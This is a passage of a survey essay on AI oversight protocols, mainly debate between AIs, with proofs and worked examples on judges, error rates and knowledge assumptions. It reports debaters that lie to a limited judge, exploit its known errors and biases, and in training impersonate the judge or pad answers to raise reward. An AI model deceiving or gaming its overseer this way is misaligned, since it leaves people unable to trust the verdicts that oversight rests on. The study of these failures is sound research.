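The shared reward is also an assumption. *The Oversight Game* shows that if each player's reward can differ from a common one by up to κ per step, a switch from asking to playing that benefits the AI can leave the human worse off by up to 4κ/(1 − γ). With the experiments' discount factor, γ = 0.99, this is 400κ. In the paper's version without a shared reward, the human can only approve or shut down. That version assumes that the proposed action is worth at least as much to her as to the AI, which excludes an AI that overvalues its own plans.

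### Correct engineering in place of shared knowledge

Under utility indifference and Nayebi's single-round theorem, the AI's obedience depends on correct engineering instead of shared knowledge. The AI obeys regardless of what it believes about the human, provided that the engineers have defined shutdown properly and built the intended utility function. *The Oversight Game* replaces only part of the shared knowledge with engineering. The system's designers can supply the shared reward, but the AI and the human still have to learn what to expect of each other.

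Soares and colleagues studied the button as a toy model and did not claim to have solved the problem. They thought a successful theory of corrigibility would probably look nothing like theirs. Nayebi is more confident and sees the remaining work as ordinary machine learning. That work includes extending the measures of truthfulness and side effects beyond chats of about 4,000 tokens, setting the weights automatically when γ is close to 1, and handling much larger sets of actions. *The Oversight Game* is meant for cases where people trust an AI too much or cannot keep up with its decisions. It does not address an AI that works against them, because the AI itself has to choose to ask.

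## Debate between AIs: agreed rules, a known judge and knowledge of the opponent

Most of the schemes so far need a person who can tell a good plan from a bad one when an AI shows it to her. Debate is a method of scalable oversight for answers that a person could not judge unaided. Two AIs argue over an answer in front of a human judge, and the winner earns a reward in training. Because one debater's gain is the other's loss, neither AI has to share the judge's goals. But the proofs assume that the debaters know the rules, know how the judge will decide, and play well against each other.

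### A zero-sum game before a limited judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, see a question and each state an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a judge picks the winner. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, telling the truth is the best way to win.

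One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She has to say how many lie in each half, and answers four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The first number is right, so Bob challenges the second. Alice divides the three into one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob challenges the two. After two more challenges, Alice is left claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge only has to check that. A judge who could never count the primes up to an enormous number can still decide such a debate, because doubling the range adds only one challenge.

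For a debate with one statement each, let H(q, x, y) be 1 if the judge sides with Alice on question q after she says x and Bob replies y. Alice can be sure of winning if some x gives H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y. Irving and colleagues extended this to longer debates and to PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only as a power of the question's length. They proved that for every problem in this class there is a fast judge H with which optimal play gives the right answer, but they did not prove that a person is such a judge.

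Alice can use such an x without any beliefs about Bob, because it wins against every reply. The debaters also can't fail to coordinate in the way the human and the robot did with the red and green lights, because in a zero-sum game any equilibrium policy for one side forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium policy for the other, and the expected result is always the same. But Alice has to know H for every reply Bob might make. The person who relies on the verdict also needs to know something about the debaters, because a lie can win if Bob is too weak to find the reply that refutes it.

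The judge and the debaters must also agree on what counts as winning. In Irving and colleagues' version, refuting any one of the opponent's points is enough, whereas competitive debaters lose marks for every point they leave unanswered. This rule keeps debates short, but human judges may find it unintuitive. If Bob makes one moving point and one misleading point, and Alice exposes the misleading one, she should win under this rule, but a judge who still believes the moving point may vote for Bob.

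In the paper's experiment, the debaters had perfect knowledge of their judge, a neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. Two programs saw the whole image. Each named a digit, one right and one wrong, and they took turns revealing pixels to support their answers. They chose each pixel by testing thousands of possible continuations on the judge itself. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels, and the honest program won 88.9% of the debates. The lies that succeeded matched the judge's weaknesses. For example, passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9 was particularly easy.

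### When the judge runs out of time

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a model in which they could prove when the true answer wins. The world w is a list of features drawn from a probability distribution π. The debaters see every feature, and the question asks for f(w), a number between 0 and 1. Each debater states a number, and then they take turns revealing features until each has revealed N. The judge starts from π, updates on these features by Bayes' rule and ends with an estimate f̂. If the debaters' answers were a₁ and a₂, the first debater's payoff is

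|f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|,

and the second's is the negative of this. Each debater therefore wants to be closer than the other to what the judge will end up believing, whether or not that is true.

The truthful answer wins if f depends on at most N features, because either debater can then reveal all of them without help. If f depends on N + 1 features, the error can be as large as possible. One of Kovařík and Carey's examples is a question whose answer is 1 if several conditions all hold and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are ten conditions and all hold. If each debater has ten arguments, Alice can show the judge every condition, and the judge's estimate f̂ reaches 1. If each has five, Alice shows five conditions while Bob reveals irrelevant facts. If the judge thinks each condition holds independently with probability 1/2, then f̂ = (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. Both debaters then do best to answer 0.03,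 although the true answer is 1.

The judge's prior matters only in the short debate. Once the judge has seen all ten conditions, its estimate is 1 whatever its prior, so Alice does not need to know the prior. In the short debate, a judge who gives each condition a probability of 0.9 reaches an estimate of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and a debater who expects this judge will answer 0.59. If the judge's probability is instead 1/2, an opponent who knows this answers (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03, and wins. Kovařík and Carey leave judges with a wrong prior to future work, but in their model a debater facing such a judge earns its reward by predicting the judge's errors.

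Their judge also ignores the fact that debaters choose what to reveal. If one of the ten conditions were false, Bob could have brought the estimate to 0 by revealing it, so his failure to do so is evidence that all ten hold. But the judge needs great confidence in Bob to rely on this. Suppose Alice always shows the first five conditions, and the judge thinks that Bob would expose any false one among the rest with probability s. If he exposes none, the probability that all ten hold rises from 1/32 to

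1 / (1 + 31(1 − s)),

which is 0.76 if s is 0.99 but only 0.24 if s is 0.9. A judge who knows the debaters' policies can learn the truth from a much shorter debate, and one who overrates Bob can become confident of something false.

A dishonest debater can also use up the time. Kovařík and Carey describe a question where revealing an unlikely problem moves the judge's estimate to 0 until the opponent reveals an equally unlikely fix. The honest debater must use one argument to answer each such problem. Designers can look for failures without knowing the true answer by swapping the order in which the debaters speak. If the final estimate changes by δ, the worst-case error is at least δ/2.

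### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half contains the lie, but sometimes he cannot find out, even though he knows there is one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this obfuscated arguments problem with an example from Beth Barnes. Alice claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two very large primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that she is wrong. She divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. To refute her, Bob has to keep choosing the interval that contains one. This amounts to factoring the number, and nobody has published a practical way to do that for large enough numbers. Alice will therefore almost certainly win, although both debaters know she is lying.

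The paper's protocol, first released in 2025 and corrected in July 2026, no longer requires Bob to find the lie. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into q sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that sub-claim, and a human judges the last one. In each round, Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly. If one sub-claim is false and neither debater can tell which, Bob gives each a 1/q chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 1/q and she gains little.

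An honest Alice needs a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each sub-answer changes with probability at most ε. If Alice can answer every sub-claim and her argument is ρ-stable, she expects at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ from a debate of depth d, whatever Bob does. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice takes a different form. For every policy A that she might use, there is a policy B for Bob such that

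E[A's payoff against B] ≤ P(A answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where Bob can make η smaller by computing more.

This is a Stackelberg condition with Alice as the leader. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct Bob's policy B by repeatedly consulting Alice's policy A, so they have to fix A first. If Alice then switches to another way of lying, the B that beat her old policy may lose to the new one. The proof shows only that a reasonably small B exists. Bob could not use the proof's procedure to find it, because the procedure compares his estimates with the truth at every step, so training would have to find it. The guarantee is also an average over a fixed distribution of questions, so a Bob who does well on that distribution may do badly on another.

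Experiments weakly suggest that a critic has to adapt to its opponent. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a language model on mathematics problems. The model played both Alice, who wrote solutions, and Bob, who criticised them, and a weaker model judged whether Alice's final answer was right. In preliminary runs, a ready-made critic that did not learn alongside Alice produced no better results than having no critic.

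### Random checks in place of a search for the lie

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the division into sub-claims but lets Bob choose among them at random. In its main example, an AI has finished a research project, and Alice claims that one of the project's statistical assumptions is justified. The debaters have agreed to accept the claim if most of the published papers on the subject are sound and support it, so each paper gives one sub-claim.

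Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers support the assumption. If her conclusion is false, no more than half of them do, so she must have lied about at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks one at random from the two thirds she named, and his chance of catching a lie is at least

(1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4.

If she says instead that 50 out of 99 papers support it, a single lie is enough to make the conclusion false. Bob would find the lie with probability 1/50 by checking one paper at random, and would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the protocol he doesn't need to find it, because she loses if he shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors in single papers.

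The table gives exact figures for 99 sub-claims. Its last row is a chain of reasoning in which every step has to be correct.

| Alice's claim | Lies needed for a false conclusion | Bob's chance of picking a lie, at least | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support it, and most must | 17 | 17/66 | 3.9 |
| 50 of 99 papers support it, and most must | 1 | 1/50 | 50 |
| All 99 steps are correct, and all must be | 1 | 1/99 | 99 |

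The general measure is called fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims for which reversing all of Alice's answers would reverse the conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ ≥ 0, keeping the total as small as possible while making the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. That total is the sensitivity. For 66 out of 99 papers, he gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 and the others 0, so the total is 66/17, or about 3.9.

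A debate of depth d starts with Alice's answer to the main question and repeats the first three steps d times:

1. Alice divides the current claim into sub-claims and answers each one. She loses if the agreed rule for combining them does not give her answer to the current claim.
2. Bob calculates the sensitivity. If it is above a fixed limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks sub-claim i with probability tᵢ divided by the total weight, and it becomes the current claim.
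4. After the last round, the human judge answers the current claim, and Alice wins if her answer was the same.

The proof needs only the definition of the weights. Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong. If she reversed all her wrong sub-answers, the rule would give the right answer, so the sub-claims she got wrong form a sensitive block. Their weights add up to at least 1, and the total is at most ρ, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice is then wrong about the new claim too, and the same reasoning applies in the next round. Over d rounds,

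P(Alice loses) ≥ ρ⁻ᵈ.

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a lying Alice loses at least one debate in 64 on average. An honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so a single loss is enough to reject an answer. Running 300 debates exposes a false answer with probability above 99%. Each debate uses one human judgement, whereas checking everything at the bottom of a tree with 99 sub-claims at every step would take 99³ = 970,299 judgements.

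Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions. Suppose every step has sensitivity at least ρ, the claims at the bottom are all different, and a checker asks the judge m questions. Then another possible set of human judgements reverses the true conclusion but changes the checker's probability of accepting it by at most mρ⁻ᵈ. To be right with probability 1 − ε in both cases, the checker needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ questions. For ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 0.01, it needs at least 63. The bound holds for each particular argument, even if an honest Bob sees the whole tree and helps the judge choose the questions.

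### A guarantee against every opponent

To calculate his weights, Bob needs the combining rule and the answers Alice has just given. He doesn't need to know which sub-claims are true, how she chooses her lies or how much she can compute. The same method therefore works against every Alice, whereas in prover-estimator debate Bob may need a different strategy if Alice lies in a new way. An honest Alice doesn't need to know Bob's policy either, since correct answers to all the sub-claims win against any policy.

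Li and colleagues call honest play a dominant strategy for both debaters. This is exactly true for Alice, because honest answers are certain to win, but only approximately true for Bob. If he knew which sub-claims Alice lies about, he could pick one of them in every round and be certain to win a single debate, while picking at random may win only one in 64. Over 300 debates, though, random picks expose her more than 99% of the time, so knowing her policy would raise his chance of exposing her by less than one percentage point.

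Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to make training more stable than a Stackelberg equilibrium would. But if Alice's reward comes from single debates, lying may lower her chance of winning by only 1/64, and training may take a long time to pick up such a weak signal.

### Agreement on how claims combine

Everyone still has to use the same rule for combining sub-claims. Li and colleagues assume it is a simple procedure that all parties agree on at the start. Alice needs it to build an argument that will pass, and Bob needs it to calculate his weights. Neither half of the proof requires one debater to know that the other knows the rule. If Alice misunderstands it, Bob's guarantee still holds, and if Bob makes a false objection, an impartial referee can overrule him. The rule must therefore be mutual knowledge among the debaters and the referee, but it need not be common knowledge.

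If Bob misunderstands the rule, the protection against lies can disappear. Suppose Alice presents a chain of 99 steps, all of which must be correct, and one is wrong. The sensitivity is 99, so Bob should object. But if he thinks only a majority of the steps must be correct, he calculates that reversing the conclusion would take 50 errors. He gets a sensitivity of 99/50, or about 2, so he lets the argument pass and picks a step at random. He finds the error with probability 1/99, when an objection would have won at once. If Alice does this at three levels, she loses about one debate in a million.

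The person who uses the result may also assume a different rule from the debaters. Suppose Alice truthfully says that 66 of the 99 papers support the assumption, and wins every debate. A reader who thinks the rule required three quarters of the papers will wrongly conclude that the assumption met this standard. More debates would not correct this mistake, because they test the sub-claims and not the reader's understanding of the rule.

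Li and colleagues require that people can easily check whether a claim has been validly divided into sub-claims, meaning that correct answers to the sub-claims give the correct answer to the whole claim. This is harder than answering one simple question at the end of a debate, because someone must be able to check the logic of every step, including steps about claims too complicated to judge directly.

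### The judge as a shared oracle

Theorists of debate usually model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that gives a fixed yes-or-no answer to every question. In Li and colleagues' model, the judge and both debaters can query the same oracle. At the bottom of the debate tree, the oracle's answer is correct by definition. The theorem therefore guarantees conclusions that follow from human judgement, even where that judgement is mistaken.

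An honest Alice can lose because she does not know this oracle well enough. Her guarantee assumes that she can answer every sub-claim as the judge would. Suppose the judge would reject 5 of the 66 papers that she sincerely counts as support. Her conclusion is still right, since 61 is a majority, but in a debate of depth 1, Bob picks one of the five with probability 5/66 and she loses. In ten such debates, she loses at least once with probability 0.55, so a rule that rejects an answer after one loss will probably reject hers. If the judge would reject 20 of the papers, only 46 remain, which is not a majority, so her conclusion is false by the oracle's standard.

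Bob never has to predict the judge, so Alice's ignorance of the judge makes debate less useful without making it easier for her to lie. It is more dangerous if she knows where the judge errs. Suppose that only 49 papers are sound, but she knows of 17 weak ones that the judge will wrongly accept. She counts these among her 66 and wins every debate, whatever Bob does, because he cannot appeal the judge's verdicts. The theorem assumes that debaters can consult the judge freely, which also lets them find such mistakes.

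Random errors do less harm, but the rule for rejecting answers has to allow for them. If the judge errs on 1% of final questions, an honest Alice has only about a 5% chance of getting through 300 debates without a loss, so the designer would have to count how often she loses. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies a protocol in which the prover states probabilities and the verifier uses a stochastic oracle to settle a dispute about one of them.

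*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) assumes that random errors average out over training and focuses on systematic ones. It requires limits on how far human judgements depart from reality and on how far a model that simulates the human judge departs from those judgements. The sketch leaves open how low these limits must be. In the example of the 17 weak papers, predictable errors about 17 of 99 papers are already too many.

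### Debaters who have to learn their judge

Real debaters can't consult a copy of the human judge, so they have to learn from verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, point out that earlier theory mostly treats the judge as known. Their debaters know only a set of possible judges that includes the real one. In each of T rounds, they see a question, debate it and hear the verdict, but nobody tells them the right answer.

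In one of their examples, the same yes-or-no question comes up in every round. A proposer states an answer and makes one of two arguments. After the useful argument, the judge gives the right answer whatever the responder says, and after the useless one, the judge accepts the responder's answer. The proposer does not know which argument is useful, and tries a new combination of answer and argument only when it loses. If the responder always agrees, there is a 1/4 chance that the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the useless argument, wins, and repeats this mistake in every round. If the responder always disagrees, the proposer loses 1.5 times on average before it combines the right answer with the useful argument.

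Lechner and colleagues conclude that debaters who minimise their worst-case number of losses can be wrong in a quarter of all rounds on average. Agreeing counts as optimal for the responder under this criterion, because in the worst case it loses every round whatever it does. But the example is a stronger objection to the criterion than to debate. Disagreeing is never worse for the responder here and is sometimes better, so a responder trained simply to win would have reason to disagree.

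Their result about unreliable judges is more worrying. For any number d greater than 1, there are problems in which the best debaters make at most d mistakes if every verdict is correct. If k verdicts are wrong, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to dk, even when the debaters cooperate to learn the answers. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a possibly wrong label after each guess, the number grows roughly in proportion to k. A debater uses each verdict to infer how the judge decides, so one wrong verdict can mislead the debater on many later questions.

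In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, debaters trained with a fixed judge learned to exploit it. Without a critic, Alice learned to write comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training she did so in about 90% of her answers. Her reward rose while her accuracy fell. Adding a critic, Bob, raised her peak accuracy by about two points to 74.7% and kept it near that level, but only when Bob had a word limit. Without one, he learned that the judge favoured long answers and won almost every debate. The researchers expect debaters to exploit the judge unless the designer restricts them.

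The written rules affected Bob's behavior less than his reward did. One version of his instructions was to confirm correct solutions, and another was to make the strongest case against Alice. He became equally hostile under both, because his reward was higher whenever she lost. Designers who want both debaters to follow the same rules therefore have to build those rules into the reward.

Kenton and colleagues also tested knowing the truth separately from knowing the judge. Bob learned to mark solutions accurately when they rewarded him for giving the correct verdict himself, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for persuading the judge of it. Theories of debate that give both sides access to the judge's answers leave out the skill of persuading the judge. A critic also has to start out knowing more than the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges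 Reward Stronger Models*, found that on code and logic problems, debate helped only when the critic was better at recognising correct answers than the judge was alone.

People may not know how they make decisions. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports an experiment in which one debater exploited a cognitive bias. Eight judges based their decision on inconsistencies in the debaters' stories, and only two of them sided with the biased debater. Of the other 188 judges, 119 sided with the biased debater, and only 55 correctly identified that debater afterwards. Judges who don't notice such an influence can't warn a designer about it, but debaters can still discover it from the judges' verdicts.

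Training needs so many verdicts that an AI model will often have to stand in for the human judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate leads human judges to correct their judgments but does not have this effect on weaker models. Debaters that train with a weaker model as judge may therefore learn that good counterarguments do not change the verdict, and would then be badly prepared for a human judge whom such arguments could persuade.

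## What debaters' knowledge of each other is worth: a measured case

Proofs about debate usually fix what the debaters know about each other, so the reader can't tell how much worse the result would be if they knew less. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) solves the same problem under two assumptions. In one version, the arguments each debater could make are common knowledge between the debaters. In the other, each debater knows only its own arguments. The judge knows neither debater's arguments in either version, so comparing the error rates shows how much the debaters' knowledge of each other affects the error rate.

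### Why an irrelevant rule can help

In Heckett and Conitzer's main example, a politician wants to know whether increases in the minimum wage have tended to go with higher or lower productivity. She consults two economists who know every past case. One wants the wage raised, the other does not, and each cares only about winning. She believes 32 of 40 past increases support one side and 8 support the other, but she does not know which side has the 32. She has time to check eight cases, so she asks each economist for four. Both can easily supply four supporting cases, so she learns nothing about which side has the 32.

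She can learn more by announcing that she prefers cases from countries with seven letters in their names. The length of a country's name has nothing to do with wages, but an economist with 32 cases is more likely than one with 8 to have some from such countries.

A smaller problem in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) shows the effect exactly. A speaker knows five facts, listed in a fixed order, each equally likely to be for or against him. The listener should agree with him if at least three are in his favour, but he can show her only two. If she accepts any two favourable facts, she is wrong in the 10 of 32 possible situations where he has exactly two. If she accepts only two that are next to each other on the list, she is wrong in the four situations where he has exactly two and they are neighbours, and in the one where he has only the first, third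 and fifth. Her probability of error falls from 10/32 to 5/32 because a speaker with three favourable facts has three pairs to choose from, while a speaker with two has only one.

### The model

A scenario s is drawn from a probability distribution P. It determines C_w(s), the arguments available to the side that should win, and C_l(s), the arguments available to the side that should lose. Each debater is equally likely to be on either side. Before the debate, the judge publishes a rule that gives each debater's probability of winning for every pair of arguments. The debaters then speak at the same time, and each makes one argument or says nothing. The error is the probability that the wrong side wins. A debate with many rounds also fits this model if we count a debater's whole plan as one argument, but the number of arguments can then become enormous.

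In the wage example, an argument is a set of four cases. The stronger economist can make 32 · 31 · 30 · 29 / 24 = 35,960 arguments, and the weaker can make 8 · 7 · 6 · 5 / 24 = 70. The politician recognises 200 historical periods that an economist might cite, so her rule has to cover about 65 million possible arguments for each side.

If the debaters know each other's arguments, each scenario is an ordinary zero-sum game. If they don't, they are playing one of Harsanyi's lottery games, in which a debater's type is the set of arguments it has. A debater must then use P to estimate what the other might say.

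### Highlighted arguments

For debaters who know each other's arguments, Heckett and Conitzer propose a rule that the politician constructs at random:

1. She goes through all the possible arguments for each economist and highlights each one with probability 0.0045056.
2. For every pair of highlighted arguments, one from each economist, she tosses a coin to decide which beats the other.
3. She publishes the highlighted arguments and the results of the coin tosses. A highlighted argument always beats one that is not highlighted, and if neither economist uses a highlighted argument, a new coin toss decides the winner.

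On average, the stronger economist has 162 highlighted arguments and the weaker has 0.3. If the weaker has Y, any given highlighted argument of the stronger economist beats all of them with probability 2⁻ʸ, where y = Y. If the stronger economist has X highlighted arguments, the probability that none of them beats everything the weaker can say is

(1 − 2⁻ʸ)ˣ, with x = X and y = Y.

The table gives our own calculation of this probability, averaged over X, for each likely value of Y.

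| Weaker economist's highlighted arguments | Probability of having this many | Probability that the stronger economist has no certain win |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.9% | below 10⁻³⁰ |
| 1 | 23.1% | below 10⁻³⁰ |
| 2 | 3.6% | below 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 3 | 0.37% | 0.000000002 |
| 4 | 0.028% | 0.00004 |
| 5 | 0.0017% | 0.006 |

Heckett and Conitzer prove that the politician can reach an error of at most 0.000035, or about one in 29,000. Their proof replaces some of these probabilities with simpler upper bounds. When we averaged the formula directly, we got about 0.0000002, or one in five million.

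Only one step of the proof uses what the debaters know about each other. The stronger economist has to know the weaker one's highlighted arguments to find an argument that beats everything the weaker one could say. The weaker economist need not know the stronger one's arguments, and neither has to know what the other knows. The politician needs both economists to know each other's highlighted arguments, because nobody can tell her in advance which economist is stronger. Mutual knowledge is therefore enough, even though the model assumes common knowledge.

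The stronger economist has to know nearly all of the weaker one's cases. Suppose the stronger economist knows only seven of the eight. Half of the 70 possible arguments use the eighth case, and there is a 15% chance that at least one of those 35 is highlighted. Against such an argument, the stronger economist can do little better than a coin toss. By our calculation, not knowing this one case raises the error to about 7%. If the stronger economist knows none of the cases, the error is about 13.5%, half the probability that the weaker one has a highlighted argument.

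### Ranked arguments

If each economist knows only their own arguments, the politician can publish a single random ranking of all the possible arguments for both economists. Whoever makes the higher-ranked argument wins. Each economist should then use their highest-ranked available argument, whatever the other does. This is a dominant strategy, so the economists need no beliefs about each other.

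The weaker economist wins only if the highest-ranked of all the available arguments is one of the weaker economist's. Every available argument is equally likely to be the highest, so in any scenario where at least one side has an argument, the average error over all orders is

|C_l(s)| / (|C_w(s)| + |C_l(s)|).

Heckett and Conitzer prove this formula but do not apply it to the wage example. By our calculation, it gives 70/(35,960 + 70), or about 0.19%, for that example. They also note that the result still holds if the debaters know each other's arguments.

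| What the economists know | Error with highlighting | Error with ranking |
|---|---|---|
| All of each other's cases | at most 0.0035% | 0.19% |
| All but one of the weaker economist's cases | about 7% | 0.19% |
| Only their own cases | about 13.5% | 0.19% |

The economists' knowledge of each other's arguments reduces the proven error by a factor of about 55, but only if the politician can rely on that knowledge. Suppose she thinks the economists know either all of each other's cases or none. She should choose highlighting only if she is at least 98.6% sure they know them all. Two copies of one AI model with the same documents might come close to this standard, but two models that have searched different sources probably would not.

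She could also make up for the missing knowledge by checking more cases. If each economist cites six, the stronger has 906,192 possible arguments and the weaker has 28, so the error with ranking is 0.003%. This is below the proven bound for highlighting with four cases each, but she has to check twelve cases instead of eight. If she could check nine, she could simply ask one economist for nine supporting cases, which only the stronger side has.

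Even with eight checks, she could do well by listening to only one economist. Suppose she asks for eight supporting cases and accepts the set only if it is on a published random list, which includes each possible set with probability 0.0000015. The stronger economist has more than ten million sets of eight, so at least one is almost certainly on the list, while the weaker economist has only one set. We calculate an error below one in a million, and neither economist needs to know anything about the other. The large advantage of common knowledge in this example therefore depends on each side presenting four cases.

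### How the advantage grows

Let r be the smallest number of arguments the better side can have, divided by the largest number the worse side can have. With ranking, the error is at most 1/(r + 1), so doubling a large r roughly halves this bound. With highlighting and common knowledge, Heckett and Conitzer prove that, as r grows, the error eventually falls below 1/rᵏ for any power k.

This may take a very large r. For r of at least 4, their general bound is

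e^(−√r/2) + (e/2)^(−r/2) + (1/e) · r^(−log₄(log₄(r)/e)).

In the wage example, r is about 514 and this formula gives 3.8%, which is worse than ranking. The much lower figure of 0.000035 comes from a more general formula, with parameters chosen to suit the example.

No rule for debaters with private information can match this faster fall in every game. To prove this, Heckett and Conitzer construct a game with m possible arguments. The better side has all of them and the worse side has n, chosen at random. The better side's own arguments therefore reveal nothing about what the worse side can say. The worse side can imitate a debater who has every argument:

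1. It works out how it would play in equilibrium if both sides had all m arguments.
2. It picks an argument in that way, and makes it if it has it. Otherwise it says nothing.
3. It has the argument with probability n/m, so it wins at least n/m times as often as it would if it had them all.

In the imagined game where both sides have every argument, the two debaters' chances of winning add up to 1. The error, averaged over which debater is on the worse side, is therefore at least n/(2m) under any rule. If the debaters know each other's arguments, the corresponding bound for this game is (2n − m)/(2m), which is zero or negative when the better side has at least twice as many arguments as the worse side.

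Ranking gives an error of n/(m + n) in this game, which is at most twice the lower bound. The judge can reach the bound by choosing one argument in advance and declaring that the first debater wins if and only if she makes that argument. The first debater can always make it if she is on the better side, and can make it with probability n/m if she is on the worse side, so the average error is n/(2m). The result does not show that ranking is the best rule for the politician, because the wage example is a different game.

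### When more arguments make things worse

Heckett and Conitzer show that, with common knowledge, giving more arguments to the side that should win cannot raise the judge's error under any fixed rule. They use a version of rock-paper-scissors to show that it can when information is private.

The worse side has one of the three gestures, chosen at random, and the better side has only the gesture that beats it. The judge uses the normal rules, tosses a coin after a draw, and rules against a debater who stays silent when the other shows a gesture. The better side always wins by showing its only gesture, so the error is zero.

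If the better side now has all three gestures, it still has the winning one but no longer knows which one that is. Under the same rules, any gesture it chooses is equally likely to win, draw or lose, so the error rises from 0 to 1/2. The judge can change the rules, but no rule has an error below 1/6, by the bound n/(2m) with n = 1 and m = 3. She can reach 1/6 by declaring that the first debater wins if and only if he shows rock.

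In the original game, the better side had a single gesture, from which it could infer what the other side had. With the new gestures, it can no longer do this. If the two sides could see each other's gestures, the better side would pick the right one and the error would be zero again. A designer who gives an honest debater more material may therefore also need to tell it what its opponent could say, or change the rule for choosing a winner.

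### What both rules take for granted

The politician checks every case, and an economist who cites a case that does not support his side loses at once. She assumes that the side with more supporting cases deserves to win. If the wrong side had the 32 cases, perhaps because misleading examples are easier to find, ranking would choose that side 99.8% of the time. The evidence would still be genuine, and it would not help if the economists knew more about each other.

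Heckett and Conitzer assume that the judge's prior is correct, but the two rules depend on it differently. The politician can draw a random ranking without any prior, and needs one only to predict the error. With highlighting, she needs the prior to choose how many arguments to highlight. Suppose she expects the weaker economist to have 8 cases, but he has 16. He then has 1,820 arguments, of which about eight are highlighted, and by our calculation the stronger economist has no certain win about half of the time. The error with ranking also rises to 1,820/37,780 (4.8%), but the economists' best strategy under ranking stays the same.

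The judge must also keep to the rule after hearing the debate. Ranking gives her some reason to do so even without a binding promise, because if both economists use their highest-ranked arguments, the one whose argument ranks higher probably has more arguments. But they will choose those arguments only if they expect her to follow the ranking. The result in Glazer and Rubinstein's *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate* likewise depends on the debaters' shared understanding of how the listener will interpret them.

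Committing to a rule in advance can matter even when the listener has no reason to break it. In an example first published in *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001), there are five facts, and the side with at least three should win. One debater shows a fact in his favour, and the other answers with one in hers. The best rule leads to the wrong result in 3 of the 32 possible situations, and following it is an equilibrium. In another equilibrium, each debater shows the next favourable fact on the list, the listener assumes that any skipped fact favours the other side, and the result is wrong in 7 situations. By committing to the better rule in advance, the listener tells the debaters which equilibrium to expect.

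*Mechanisms with Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) proves that commitment has no value in a class of related problems where randomisation does not help either. At least one of Heckett and Conitzer's games is outside that class, because a rule with coin tosses has an error of 5% in it, while every rule without coin tosses has an error of at least 5.6%.

A judge may also not need checkable evidence if she has some information of her own. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) models an expert who knows a number between −1 and 1 and a quack who knows nothing about it. Each tells the judge a number, and she tries to pick the expert. Her own estimate of the number is off by at most ε. In the equilibrium that is best for her, the expert tells the truth and the quack names a number at random. She rejects any number more than ε from her estimate. If both numbers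 pass, she favours the more extreme one, which removes the quack's incentive to give a safe answer near the middle.

We calculate that the judge picks the quack with probability ε/2 − ε²/6, or about 4.8% if ε is 0.1. Hörner and Onuchic prove that committing to a rule in advance could not improve her chances. Their model still assumes that the expert and the quack have common knowledge of which one is the expert.

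Finally, debaters must be able to use the published rule. Under highlighting, the politician would have about 290,000 highlighted arguments for each economist and 85 billion coin tosses between them. A computer could generate these from a short published code, but the stronger economist would still have to search for a winning argument. Ranking is easier to use, but it also rewards a complete search. If the stronger economist looked at only 1,000 random arguments out of the 35,960 available, while the weaker one looked at all 70, the error would rise from 0.19% to 70/1,070, or 6.5%. Heckett and Conitzer leave open when debaters will respond well to a rule too large to write out in full.

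## Market-based oversight: one prior for buyers, sellers and judges

Market-based oversight pays AIs for information, whereas debate rewards them for beating an opponent. The payment depends on how far the information moves a person's beliefs or how much it improves her decisions. The value assigned to the information therefore depends on the prior of whoever judges it, and most of the proofs assume that the buyer, the sellers and the judge share the same prior.

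### Market making

Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, turned debate into a scheme with two models. One, which we will call the predictor, forecasts what a person will finally believe. The other, the arguer, writes arguments that change the forecast. For a yes-or-no question, training repeats these steps:

1. The predictor sees the question and all arguments so far, and forecasts the probability pₜ that the person will give to "yes" at the end.
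2. The arguer sees the forecast and writes the argument that it expects to change the forecast most.
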